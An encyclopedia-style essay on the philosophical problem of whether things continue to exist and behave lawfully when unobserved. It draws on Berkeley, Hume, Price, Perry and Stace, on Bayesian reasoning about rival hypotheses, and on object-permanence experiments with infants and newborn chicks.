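# Does the world stay the same when no one is looking? The problem of unobserved states

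## What exactly is being asked?

The problem of unobserved states belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasons for belief. It arises in ordinary situations, such as when someone lights a fire at eight o'clock, goes out, and comes back at nine to a heap of embers. Nobody saw the logs burn down, but almost everyone would say that they did, at the usual rate and from the usual causes, and would find a request for reasons a little odd. The problem is to say what reasons there are for believing this, if any.

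Observation here means perception by a person, and a thing is unobserved when nobody is perceiving it, although somebody could be. A thing can be unobserved even in a room full of people if something hides it. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, mentions a table completely hidden by a cloth.

The story of the fire combines three questions. Did the fire exist at all between eight and nine? If it did, did it obey the laws that watched fires obey, so that wood turned to ash at the usual rate? And can anybody know either of these things? The answers can differ. A fire might exist all evening and yet stand still whenever the room empties. It might also obey the usual laws all evening without anybody having good reason to think so. Even people who agree that the fire existed can disagree about what existed. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley (1685–1753)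 denied that matter exists, but held that the furniture persists when people leave, as ideas in the mind of God.

It also matters which unobserved things are at issue. Tomorrow's sunrise is unobserved only because it has not happened yet, and anyone who doubts it can check in the morning. The sun's present state is similar, because sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach us. As Russell points out, the sun could have ceased to exist within the last eight minutes without changing what we see now, though we would find out within the next eight.

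Waiting does not help with the fire. Somebody could have stayed in the room, but nobody did, and the hour is over. The embers and the warm chimney are evidence about that hour, but no one will ever perceive it. Posting a guard the following night would only allow someone to watch a different hour. Berkeley's examples and Russell's table are cases of this sort, which have given philosophers the most trouble.

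Other things are unobservable in principle, because the laws of nature or logic prevent anyone from ever observing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), an essay on reasoning about what cannot be detected, gives the example of a photon, a particle of light, fired toward one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. Nothing can overtake it, and because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, after a certain time no news of the photon could reach Earth, even if a distant civilisation caught it and set off at once to report. In a variant, people travel by spaceship to found a colony too far away to send a message home. The passengers can observe their own ship, so it is unobservable only to those who stayed behind. But those who stayed behind had to decide whether the colony was worth launching, and they could hardly do so without some view about whether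 it would go on existing. *The Fabric of Real Things*, another essay on what makes a belief meaningful, describes the statement that such a ship continues to exist as true but untestable.

Philosophers of science also use the word "unobservable" for kinds of things, such as positrons, that people cannot detect with their unaided senses. The puzzle here is a separate one, about things people can easily see, such as a burning log, and it concerns only the times when nobody is looking at them.

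### The falling tree

Most people meet the subject through a riddle: if a tree falls in a forest and nobody is there to hear it, does it make a sound? People usually credit Berkeley, as does a project page on monitoring city trees from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, but he asks the question in no surviving text. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley discusses whether trees in a park and books in a closet exist when nobody is there to perceive them, and doesn't mention the sound the trees make. Zimmer (2005), in *If a tree falls*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a 1935 *Washington Post* article as an example of the later habit of linking the riddle to Berkeley.

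The riddle seems to have started as entertainment in small American towns. Lighter (2020), in *If a tree falls*, found a newspaper item of June 1853 announcing a debate at a village lyceum, a local society for lectures and discussion, on the question "If a tree falls, and no one hears it, does it make a noise?" O'Toole (2020), in *If a tree falls*, reports a printing about seven weeks older, from White Plains, New York. For a long time the earliest known version was from June 1883, when The Chautauquan, the magazine of a home-study circle, asked whether a tree falling on an island with no human beings would make a sound. The editors answered no, because sound is "the sensation excited in the ear". By 1910, Charles Riborg Mann and George Ransom Twiss had included the riddle among the exercises in their textbook *Physics*.

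*Scientific American* answered the question twice, and Zimmer reprints both replies. In 1884 the editors said that the falling tree makes the air vibrate, but that without ears there is no sound. In 1905 they said that sound is vibration in the air, so the tree makes the same noise whether or not anyone is near. The replies differ only in whether they call the vibration "sound", and no discovery about trees or air led to the change.

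Yudkowsky's *Disputing Definitions* (2008) turns this into a dialogue. Albert insists that the tree makes a sound, Barry insists that it does not, and they consult a dictionary, which lists both meanings. They agree about everything that happens in the forest: the roots snap, the trunk hits the ground, vibrations spread, and no brain registers them. Yudkowsky's remedy is to give each meaning its own made-up word, which leaves them nothing to argue about. This seems right but incomplete, because Albert opens by saying that the world does not change when nobody is looking. That claim is about the forest, not a word, and it drops out of the conversation only because Barry never challenges it.

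Russell's vocabulary keeps the two meanings of "sound" apart. A sense-datum is what is immediately present in perception, such as a patch of colour, a noise, a smell or a felt hardness, as distinct from the physical object that people take it to reveal. Russell argues for the distinction on the grounds that sense-data vary while the object supposedly stays the same. A table of one uniform brown looks white where it reflects the light, the white patches shift when the viewer moves, and no two people see quite the same distribution of colours. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) had earlier used the word "impression" for much the same thing. Russell assumes that a sense-datum stops when perception stops, so the brown patch disappears when the eyes close, and the knocking stops when the knuckles leave the wood. By definition, then, an unheard tree produces no auditory sense-datum,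 but it remains an open question whether the physical events take place.

*The hard problem of tree vibrations*, an essay drafted for the online forum LessWrong, isolates the remaining question: when a tree falls with no person nearby, and no recording device whose contents a person will later check, does the air still vibrate, and what reason is there to think so? Defining terms does not settle this. Leaving a tape recorder by the tree does not settle it either, because both parties already agree about what the recorder would pick up and are asking about trees without one.

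### The hypotheses in competition

The ordinary answer, which we can call the continuity hypothesis, is that things go on existing and obeying the same laws while unobserved. It covers both the existence and the behaviour of an unobserved fire, and someone who rejects it can deny either.

Some rival hypotheses are easy to test. If fires stop burning whenever the room is empty and resume when a person comes in, the logs should look the same at nine o'clock as they did at eight. If fires vanish for good once nobody is watching, the hearth should be bare. Finding embers at nine counts heavily against both. Each of these hypotheses is a simple rival, meaning one that says things vanish or change while unobserved and that predicts something different on our return.

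An opponent can repair the proposal by saying that the fire stops existing when the door closes, and that when the door opens, embers appear exactly as an hour of burning would have left them, at the same temperature. If a neighbour reports having seen smoke from the chimney, the opponent adds that the smoke appeared too. If a thermometer in the room has traced a curve on paper, the opponent adds that the curve also appeared, just as a real fire would have produced it. Doing this for every possible observation produces a matched rival, a hypothesis that things vanish or change while unobserved but that predicts exactly the same observations as the continuity hypothesis. Two theories that agree about every possible observation are empirically equivalent, so the continuity hypothesis and its matched rivals are empirically equivalent by design. A rival that doesn't account for the neighbour's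 smoke is still a simple rival, and the smoke is evidence against it.

Probability theory gives an exact account of the difference. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift the balance between two hypotheses. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

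$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ are the probability of $H_1$ divided by the probability of $H_2$. A prior probability is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and a posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, $P(E \mid H)$. Likelihood is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate.

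A neighbour is at home one evening in three, so the prior odds on "at home" are 1 to 2. The kitchen light is on 90% of the time when the neighbour is at home, and is left on by mistake 15% of the time when the neighbour is out. Tonight the light is on. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so the posterior odds on "at home" are 1/2 × 6 = 3, or a probability of 75%. If the light instead runs on a timer and is on 90% of the time whether the neighbour is in or out, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1. The odds then stay at 1 to 2, and watching the window for longer does not change them.

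For the simple rivals, the fire is like the first version of the kitchen light. The continuity hypothesis predicts embers at nine, and they are close to impossible if fires stand still in empty rooms, so the ratio is enormous. For a matched rival, the fire is like the light on the timer. Embers are equally probable on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1, and multiplying the ratios from a thousand such evenings still gives 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general condition that two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they assign different likelihoods to some possible outcome. The continuity hypothesis and a matched rival assign the same likelihood to every outcome, so no amount of looking should change the odds a person gives them.

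### Two neighbouring doubts

This problem is distinct from the general problem of induction, which is the problem of what entitles anyone to reason from cases they have examined to cases they have not. The two overlap, because the continuity hypothesis extends to unwatched fires what people have learned from watched ones. But a sceptic about induction doubts predictions that can later be checked, such as the prediction that the sun will rise. Even if induction worked perfectly for everything people will ever observe, that would not settle what happens in the empty room. Past experience would then guarantee embers at nine o'clock, but there would be embers at nine under both the continuity hypothesis and its matched rival.

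The other doubt is that all experience might be a dream. Russell concedes that this is logically possible, though he sees no reason whatever to believe it. René Descartes (1596–1650) had imagined a demon who deceives the senses with unreal things. Doubts like these apply even to a fire that someone is watching. The problem of unobserved states can arise for someone who accepts that the watched fire is a real physical object and that other people exist, and who wants to know only what happened to the fire during the hour when everyone was out.

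The difference affects what may count as evidence. Russell observes that other people's testimony is no evidence against the dream hypothesis, because we know other people only through sights and sounds that the dream might contain. Testimony about the fire, however, is good evidence. If a guest had stayed behind and seen the logs burn, the fire would have been observed during that hour, and we would be asking instead about whatever the guest was not looking at.

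## Why do we believe that unseen things continue?

Hardly anyone compares hypotheses before believing that the fire burned down in the empty room. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume took it for granted that bodies exist and asked what causes us to believe that they continue to exist when unseen.

Hume distinguishes the belief that things continue when nobody perceives them from the belief that they exist independently of any mind. He thinks each implies the other, because a thing that outlasts every perception of it cannot depend on perception. But he thinks people come to believe in continuity first, and that belief in independence follows without much thought. He considers whether the belief comes from the senses, reason or the imagination.

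The senses cannot produce the belief that unseen things continue, because they would have to keep working after they had stopped. Someone who has left a room cannot see whether the fire in it is still burning. In *Hume's Theory of the External World*, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price (1940) points out that the senses don't support the opposite belief either. We cannot tell from the look of a flame whether it will vanish when we close our eyes.

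Hume denies that sight alone shows us that things are outside us. His paper appears to lie beyond his hand, the table beyond the paper, and the fields beyond the window. But he argues that he knows his hand, like the table, only through impressions, and that sight does not reveal distance without some reasoning and experience.

Reason doesn't explain the belief either. Philosophers may have arguments for the existence of matter, but very few people have heard them, and even children believe in lasting objects. The arguments also lead to a different conclusion. The philosophers Hume had in mind, followers of Descartes and John Locke, held that what we immediately perceive exists only in the mind, and that matter itself has shape and size but no colour. Ordinary people think that the thing they see, including its red glow, stays in the grate when they leave. An argument for the philosophers'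 view can hardly have caused the ordinary one. Hume adds that we learn what causes what by repeatedly finding two things together, and nobody has ever found a perception together with an unperceived object.

That leaves the imagination, which in Hume's theory carries the mind from one idea to another. Something about certain impressions must prompt it, because people do not treat all their impressions alike. They take the moderate warmth of a fire to be in the fire, but not the pain they feel when they come too close. The difference cannot be explained by how strong an impression is or by whether it is involuntary, since pain is both strong and involuntary. Price gives the example of an after-image of the sun, which is much brighter than the inside of a dimly lit church. People believe that the church is still there when they look away, but they do not believe this of the after-image.

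### Constancy and coherence

Hume thinks we believe that some things continue unseen because of how our impressions of them return after a break. The mountains, houses and trees outside his window look the same after he has shut his eyes or turned his head, and so do his bed, table, books and papers. He calls this constancy. Other things change while he is away, but in ways he expects, which he calls coherence. When he comes back to his room after an hour, the fire is not as he left it, but he has watched other fires change in the same way in the same time.

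Hume's main example of coherence begins with him sitting upstairs, facing the fire, and perceiving only what is within a few yards of him. He hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, and a porter brings him a letter from a friend who says he is two hundred leagues away.

If nothing existed except what Hume was perceiving, each of these events would break a rule he has learned from experience. That noise has always come from a moving door, but he sees no door. Human bodies are heavy and do not rise through the air, so the porter needed stairs to reach the upstairs room. The letter needed posts and ferries to carry it across a sea and a continent. Hume could decide that his rules were wrong, but he keeps them by supposing that the door, the stairs and the sea were there all along. He says that hardly a moment of his life passes without a similar case.

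Price shows that our causal rules hold only if we count things that we did not perceive. The rule "whenever I hear that creak, I see a door move" is refuted if I blink at the wrong moment. Price imagines a being that learns from experience much as we do, but drops a generalisation as soon as a case appears to go against it. If it heard a creak without seeing a door, it would conclude that there may be no rules about noises at all. Price thinks that people also have a tendency, which this being lacks, to go on supposing that there is order when they cannot see any.

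Hume argues that once the mind has begun to find regularity, it carries on past the evidence, like a galley that keeps moving after the rowers stop. He needs this principle because he thinks habit alone cannot lead us to suppose more regularity than we perceive. He had already used it to explain how people come to think of perfect equality. They compare two lengths by eye, correct the result with a measuring rod, then with a finer one, and end by imagining a standard that nothing could correct, although nobody has ever used one. In the same way, our interrupted views of the door, the stairs and the fire already show some regularity, and we complete it by supposing that these things continue to exist when we don't see them.

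### From two glimpses to one thing

Hume admits that this momentum is too weak to support a belief in all external bodies, so he relies mainly on constancy. His explanation starts with identity over time, which he takes to mean that an object stays unchanged and uninterrupted while time passes. Someone gets this idea by staring at a table for a minute, for example.

Suppose the person closes their eyes and opens them again. They have had two impressions of the table with a gap between them, so strictly speaking there are two things. But the impressions are so alike that the mind moves from the first to the second with almost no effort, which feels much like staring at the table without a break. The person therefore takes the two impressions for one.

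A person who blinks while looking at a table can overlook the gap in their view, but after a longer absence they cannot help remembering it. They still want to say that the table is the same one, yet they know that their view of it was interrupted. Hume thinks that the mind finds such contradictions uncomfortable, so it supposes that the impression went on existing in the interval without anybody having it. Hume calls this a fiction. It becomes a belief because, in his theory, believing something is just having a lively idea of it, and the memories from either side of the gap lend this idea their liveliness.

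Hume thinks our ordinary belief that what we see continues unseen is false. If you press one eye with a finger, everything you see doubles. Nobody supposes that both images last, and since the two are of the same kind, Hume concludes that neither does and that impressions depend on our eyes and nerves. Philosophers who notice this say that impressions come and go, while the separate objects that cause and resemble them remain. Hume calls their theory "the monstrous offspring of two principles". He thinks nobody would have come up with it without first holding the ordinary belief and then finding that they could not defend it.

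### Price's simplification

Price calls this a "nightmare story". He finds it incredible that children go through so much confusion and self-deceit whenever they think of a hat or a shoe as lasting, and he traces the trouble to Hume's account of identity. Even a steady look at a table has successive parts. If a squeak stops while we are looking, an earlier part of the look accompanies the squeak and a later part accompanies silence. When we say that the table is the same as it was a minute ago, we mean that these parts belong to one continuous series. Someone who blinks and calls it the same table has therefore only ignored a gap in the series, not mistaken two things for one.

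Price then argues that constancy and coherence are the same thing. Let ABCDE be the stages of a fire burning down, which someone has watched from beginning to end on many evenings. On other evenings the person leaves the room for a while and sees only AB…E, A…DE or A…E. The stages they see come in the usual order and at the usual times, wherever the gap falls. Price calls this gap-indifference. The broken series reminds the person of the complete one, and the imagination fills in what is missing. A table's stages all look alike, so its complete series is AAAAA, and its constancy is coherence in a series with little or no change.

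This improves on Hume's version, which gives wrong answers. Price sees Jones eating cold beef at half past one and again at half past seven. If a close resemblance between two glimpses were enough to fill the gap between them, Price ought to believe that Jones has been eating beef for six hours. He doesn't, because on other days he has seen what Jones, or people like Jones, do between lunch and dinner, and he fills the gap by comparing this interrupted series with those fuller ones.

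We also don't need to have seen the whole series even once. People would say they have often watched a man walk all the way across a college quadrangle, but they almost certainly blinked at least once each time. Price compares them to a scholar who has several damaged copies of a Roman inscription but no complete one. The scholar can restore each copy from the others, as long as they are not all missing the same corner. Similarly, we blink at different points in different walks, so we can fill the gaps in one walk with what we saw in others.

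Price's account also explains why we sometimes suppose that our feelings exist when we do not feel them, which Hume wrongly said we never do. People ask "Are you still angry with me?" after a long absence, as if the anger could have lasted through nights of sleep. Price points out that feelings can show gap-indifference too. Humiliation often leads to resentment and then to a hostile act, and sometimes a person notices only the humiliation and the act. We then tend to suppose that the resentment was there unnoticed, much as we suppose that the stairs were there when the porter came up.

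### Is the belief learned?

Hume and Price both think this belief depends on experience. Hume says we would never believe that bodies continue without memory of earlier sensations, and Price thinks the idea would not even occur to us if we had never met a gap-indifferent series. If they are right, a creature should not expect hidden things to persist until it has seen things come back.

Psychologists have studied a closely related expectation, called object permanence, that an object still exists when something hides it. This is narrower than the continuity hypothesis because it concerns objects hidden from one infant or animal, usually for seconds and often while an experimenter knows where they are. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants acquire object permanence at about nine months. Before that age, a baby who sees a toy disappear under a cloth does not lift the cloth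 to get it, although it can lift cloths and grasp toys.

Perhaps younger babies know that the toy is there, but cannot yet combine two actions to reach it. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore used a test that required only looking. They showed 21 infants, aged five months and twelve days on average, a screen that swung up from the floor like a drawbridge and over to the other side, through 180 degrees. They repeated this until the infants lost interest, or habituated, which they defined as looking time falling by at least half. They then put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen seemed to swing the full 180 degrees, through the box, and then came back to reveal the box intact.

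An infant who forgot about the hidden box should have found the shorter swing more interesting, because it was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event. If there were no real difference, a result this strong would turn up about four times in ten thousand. Another 22 infants saw the box placed to the side, where the screen could not hit it, and showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds believe that the box is still there and that the screen cannot pass through it. *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009) describes this violation-of-expectation method as the most widely used alternative to tests that require infants to act.

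In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the test with younger infants. This time, the control infants saw the screen move with nothing behind it. The third experiment replaced the box with a Mr. Potato Head toy and had no control group. "Fast" infants are those who reached the habituation criterion within six or seven trials.

| Average age in the experiment | Group | Full swing | Shorter swing |
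|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months 14 days | Object behind screen (12 infants) | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| | No object (12) | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3 months 24 days | Object, fast (9) | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| | Object, slow (11) | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |
| | No object, fast (7) | 17.1 s | 19.8 s |
| | No object, slow (12) | 20.3 s | 18.3 s |
| 3 months 15 days | Object, fast (12) | 22.0 s | 14.2 s |
| | Object, slow (12) | 23.2 s | 26.4 s |

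The result at four and a half months is clear. At three and a half months there was no effect across the whole group, and Baillargeon separated fast from slow only after looking at the data from the second experiment. That division would be weak evidence on its own, but it gave the same pattern in the third experiment. The infants who expected the box to be there were wrong, because an experimenter lowered it out of the way on a moving platform once the screen had hidden it, and raised it again before the screen came down.

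### Surprise or familiarity?

Infants may look longer at an event without being surprised by it. They sometimes prefer what is new, and sometimes prefer what is familiar if they have not finished taking it in. In the screen experiments, the impossible event is also the one with the familiar 180-degree swing. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* that a preference for the familiar could explain the whole result.

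Their model starts from a general level of looking, $L$, and adds or subtracts three effects. $S$ is the effect of the screen's swing, added if the swing differs from the one in habituation and subtracted if it is the same. $B$ does the same for the presence of the box. $P$ is added if the event is impossible and subtracted if it is possible. For infants who habituated to the full swing without a box, the model gives

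$$\text{impossible event} = L - S + B + P$$

$$\text{possible event} = L + S + B - P$$

The difference, $2P - 2S$, can be positive because infants are surprised by impossible events ($P > 0$) or because they prefer the familiar swing ($S < 0$). The 1985 test trials alone cannot separate these explanations.

To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues divided 36 infants of about five and a half months into three groups and habituated each group to a different event: the full swing without a box, the possible event or the impossible event. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short swing without a box. Adding $P$ to the model did not improve its fit (p = 0.92). The twelve infants who repeated the 1985 conditions looked at the impossible event for an average of 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7, the reverse of the original finding, although the difference was not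 significant. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the swing on three trials beforehand were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it on seven.

The objection fits one of Baillargeon's results well. The fast infants in the second experiment, who looked longer at the full swing, had watched the screen for about 181 seconds during habituation, against 255 for the slow ones, so they may have had more left to take in. The objection has more trouble explaining the control groups. If infants just liked the familiar swing, they should have liked it without the box too. Without a box, the model predicts a difference of $-2S$. The older control infants looked 1.1 seconds less at the full swing, so $S$ is about half a second. With the box, the difference was 11.5 seconds, so $P$ must be about 6 seconds. This calculation assumes that $S$ was the same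 in two groups of only twelve infants, and Bogartz and colleagues found that it varied a good deal from one infant to another. Still, familiarity alone does not explain the 1987 figures, nor does surprise explain those from 2000.

Even if the infants were surprised, they might have learned what to expect. Baillargeon leaves open whether infants are born with the idea that objects last or with a way of learning it quickly from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of and behind things. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can move about soon after birth or hatching, likewise treats the infant evidence as compatible with both early learning and unlearned abilities. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control everything an animal sees from the start, which nobody can do with a human baby.

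### Chicks in an altered world

Chicks walk soon after hatching and become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother. If the object goes out of sight, they try to get back to it. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, chicks as young as two days pass some tests with completely hidden objects but fail others.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers that displayed a virtual room. For the first four days, each of eight chicks saw a single object moving about, with nothing for it to go behind. In the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen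 hiding the object. In a harder version, a screen moved to the middle of the room, covered the object, and carried it back to one side. A chick that just went to where it had last seen the object would have gone to the middle, but seven of the eight chicks favoured the correct screen.

These chicks had never seen an object go behind another and come back, but they had presumably blinked and turned their heads, which are the interruptions Hume and Price start from. So the experiment rules out one way of learning that hidden things persist, but leaves gap-indifference as a possible source of the belief.

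The second experiment is harder to explain on Hume's account. Wood and colleagues raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen, and four in a world where it always came out from behind a different one. In the second world, the object continued to exist but changed places without crossing the space between the screens. Both worlds were perfectly regular, and the chicks saw thousands of these events. If they formed their expectations from the regularities they perceived, the chicks in the second world should have learned to wait at the other screen. But in the first minute of the tests, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind.

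Only four chicks were tested per world, although each completed many trials, and these tests did not include the harder version with the moving screen. A chick might therefore go to where it last saw the object without any belief about where it is now. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that moved in visible jumps did worse on tests of object permanence. They suggest that the expectation forms before hatching, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina in connected patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. If that is right, the chick's brain has had something like practice with lasting objects before it has seen any. We don't know whether the same is true of people, but they too may start to form the expectation before they see anything.

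### Does the cause of the belief tell us whether it is true?

Hume had expected to conclude that we should trust our senses. By the end of the section he felt the opposite, because he could not see how "such trivial qualities of the fancy" could lead to anything solid. He also predicted that, whatever his readers thought while reading him, they would believe in the external world within an hour.

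Hume's explanation alone does not justify his discouragement. Price complains that Hume keeps confusing psychological questions with philosophical ones, and the complaint applies here. Someone may believe that there is no largest prime number only because a friend said so, but the belief is still true and can be proved. Children believe in lasting objects, so argument did not produce the belief, but an argument might still support it. Hume's claim that the ordinary belief is false rests instead on the experiment of pressing a finger against the eye. At most, that experiment shows that impressions stop when perception stops. It counts against the burning logs continuing unseen only if the logs are impressions.

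The origin of the belief matters if someone offers the belief itself as evidence, on the grounds that everybody shares it and nobody can shake it off. The strength of this evidence depends on whether we would have the belief even if it were false. The chicks in the altered world acted as if hidden objects stay where they went, even though hidden objects in that world never did, so their behavior was not evidence of what that world was like.

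One reply is that chicks have this expectation because it has served them well. In an ordinary farmyard, a hen that walks behind a fence is still there a moment later, and chicks that searched elsewhere would have been less likely to survive. This is a reasonable argument against the simple rivals, because if hidden hens regularly turned up in other places, natural selection would probably have produced chicks that looked for them there. But suppose a matched rival is true, and the hen stops existing whenever she is out of sight. A chick that goes to look will find her just as often, and will be just as likely to survive and reproduce. Natural selection would then produce the same expectation in chicks, and presumably in people, as if the hen had been there the whole time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so our shared belief in the unseen hen does not change the odds that she was there.

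## Why might no observation be able to settle it?

A gardener can test whether light affects seedlings by growing one tray on a windowsill and another in a dark cupboard, then looking at both. We can't test whether watching affects a candle by comparing a watched candle with an unwatched one, because anyone who checks the unwatched candle is watching it.

The difficulty takes its name from *The Ego-centric Predicament* (1910), an essay by the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. Anyone who looks for a thing that no one is conscious of becomes conscious of it by finding it.

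*Perry, the 'Ego-Centric Predicament', and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy* (Neuber, 2022) recounts how Perry made the point using two of John Stuart Mill's methods for discovering causes. The method of agreement looks for what all the cases share. If everyone who fell ill after a dinner had eaten the oysters, the oysters may be the cause. The method of difference needs a contrasting case, ideally a guest who ate everything except the oysters and stayed well. Someone studying the effect of observation on candles can collect any number of cases with an observer but none without one, so they can use only the method of agreement.

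Perry was arguing against idealists, who hold that things depend on some mind to exist. Idealism dominated American philosophy in Perry's youth, and Josiah Royce, who taught Perry at Harvard, held that reality itself is an idea. Perry thought the predicament was no evidence for idealism, even though everything anyone has ever found has stood in relation to a mind. That fact supports only the empty conclusion that all known things are known, and it is a mistake to go on to conclude that all things are known. Similarly, a pollster who works by telephone will find that everyone who answers has a telephone, however many numbers the pollster dials. Perry (1929), in *Present Philosophical Tendencies*, lists the argument from "the circumstantial presence of the knower in all cases of things known" among the errors of idealism.

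A pollster who reaches people only by telephone can't conclude from the survey that everyone has a telephone, or that some people don't. Likewise, our inability to observe unobserved things doesn't support idealism, but it also deprives the idealist's opponent of the most direct kind of evidence. Perry hoped to get around this predicament by analyzing exactly what a knower is, what a thing is, and what it is for a knower to know a thing. Philosophers could then say what happens to a thing when somebody comes to know it. This may help somewhat. For instance, we know that eyes take in light that has already left the candle, so looking at a flame should do nothing to it. But people learned this from candles they were watching, and someone who doubts that unwatched candles exist will also doubt that they give off light.

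### Stace's argument

Stace (1934), in *The Refutation of Realism*, drew a more cautious conclusion than the idealists had. Realism here is the view that some things exist while nobody is perceiving them. The title answers G. E. Moore's *The Refutation of Idealism*, which had appeared in the same journal, Mind, in 1903. Stace did not try to show that realism is false, only that "no proof of the existence of unexperienced objects is possible". The argument runs roughly as follows:

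1. We can have reason to believe that a thing exists unperceived only by perceiving that it does or by inferring it from what we perceive.
2. Nobody perceives a thing existing unperceived.
3. No description of what people perceive entails that anything exists unperceived, so deduction cannot get us there.
4. Induction extends what we have found in observed cases to further cases, and nobody has observed a case of unperceived existence.
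5. So nobody has any reason to believe that anything exists unperceived.

The second premise is true by definition. The third depends on what makes a deduction valid, which is that anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. "Anna saw a tall candle at eight and a short one at eleven, and there was no candle at half past nine" is strange but not contradictory. The fourth premise relies on the usual picture of induction, in which someone sees many black ravens and concludes that the next one will be black. Here, they would need to have found many things that existed while nobody perceived them, and nobody could have collected such evidence.

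In an online philosophy forum debate with Aaron R and gurugeorge, PossibleAaran gives a shorter version of the argument that allows for testimony. A person can know that a thing has some property only if they were once aware of that property, or if their information traces back to someone who was. Nobody can be aware of a thing existing unperceived, so nobody can know that anything does. PossibleAaran stresses that the argument doesn't require certainty or depend on doubting memory. A method that was right more often than not would be enough, but there doesn't seem to be one.

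### A candle left alone for three hours

Suppose a candle is 20 cm tall and burns 2 cm an hour. Somebody lights it at eight o'clock, leaves it in an empty room, and comes back at eleven. On the continuity hypothesis, the candle should measure 20 − (3 × 2) = 14 cm. On a simple rival hypothesis, the candle vanishes when the door closes and returns unchanged when the door opens, so it should still measure 20 cm.

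The ruler shows 14 cm. Draughts can make a candle burn a little faster or slower, so we can give this reading a probability of 0.9 if the candle burned the whole time. If the candle came back as it was, somebody must have misread the ruler by 6 cm, which we can give a probability of 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000. Even a person who started at 100 to 1 against continuity should now favour it by 90 to 1.

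In the matched rival hypothesis, the candle vanishes and returns as if it had burned. This hypothesis also predicts 14 cm, with the same allowance for draughts, so its likelihood is also 0.9 and the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against continuity, with this rival as the alternative, should stay at 100 to 1. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later discussed a man who thinks that things vanish in much this way.

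One measurement leaves many simple rival explanations possible. Perhaps the candle comes back shorter but cold, or perhaps it vanishes only when its owner leaves. People can test these too, and can get some of the evidence before anybody opens the door. For example, the owner can push a nail into the wax 4 cm from the top and listen for it to drop onto a tin tray after two hours.

| What people find | Simple rival that this refutes | What a matched rival says instead |
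|---|---|---|
| The wax around the wick is liquid and the air is warm. | The candle returns shorter, but cold. | Liquid wax and warm air appear along with it. |
| A guest stays behind and sees the candle burn. | The candle vanishes whenever its owner leaves. | It vanishes only when nobody at all perceives it. |
| From the street, a neighbour sees the shadow of a vase creep up the blind as the flame sinks. | The candle's light vanishes with it. | The shadow moves as it would if there were a flame. |
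| Someone next door hears the nail drop at ten. | Nothing happens in the room until a person comes in. | The sound occurs at ten, but no nail makes it. |
| A clock in the room, started at eight, shows eleven. | Time stops in empty rooms. | The clock appears with its hands at eleven. |
| A camera left running has recorded a flame. | The candle vanishes, but cameras go on working normally. | The film appears with pictures of a flame on it. |

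Anyone who believed a hypothesis in the middle column would have good reason to give it up. The right-hand column shows how a defender of the view that unobserved things vanish revises each hypothesis to make the same predictions as the continuity hypothesis, as with the fire.

The copying also has to go well beyond the candle. In *An Argument Against Realism*, a thread on the same forum started by PessimisticIdealism (2019), a contributor called Marchesk points out that the ground holds us up when we are not aware of it, and that we are unaware of most of our own bodies most of the time. Someone who says only perceived things exist must therefore explain how a person can keep walking and thinking if their heart doesn't exist while no one perceives it. They can adopt a matched rival hypothesis, in which everything happens as it would if the heart existed. This makes the hypothesis very large,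 but its predictions are still the same.

### Does a camera count?

Someone might object that the camera in the table does more than leave a trace, since it observes the candle when no person does. In a later debate, gurugeorge and PossibleAaran argue about this using the example of a sheet of paper in a closed drawer. gurugeorge suggests putting a camera in the drawer. PossibleAaran replies that a camera is an extension of perception, so the picture shows only that the paper exists when somebody photographs it, and leaves open whether it exists when it is neither perceived nor photographed.

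Marchesk proposes taking a picture every nanosecond. A computer elsewhere checks each picture and pays a cent into a bank account if it shows paper. The account would gain 600 million dollars a minute with nobody looking at the paper, the camera or the computer. PossibleAaran accepts that the paper exists for every picture, but asks whether it still exists once somebody takes the camera away. Ordinary cameras also leave longer gaps between pictures. A film camera that takes 24 frames a second, with its shutter open half the time, would miss an hour and a half of the candle's three hours.

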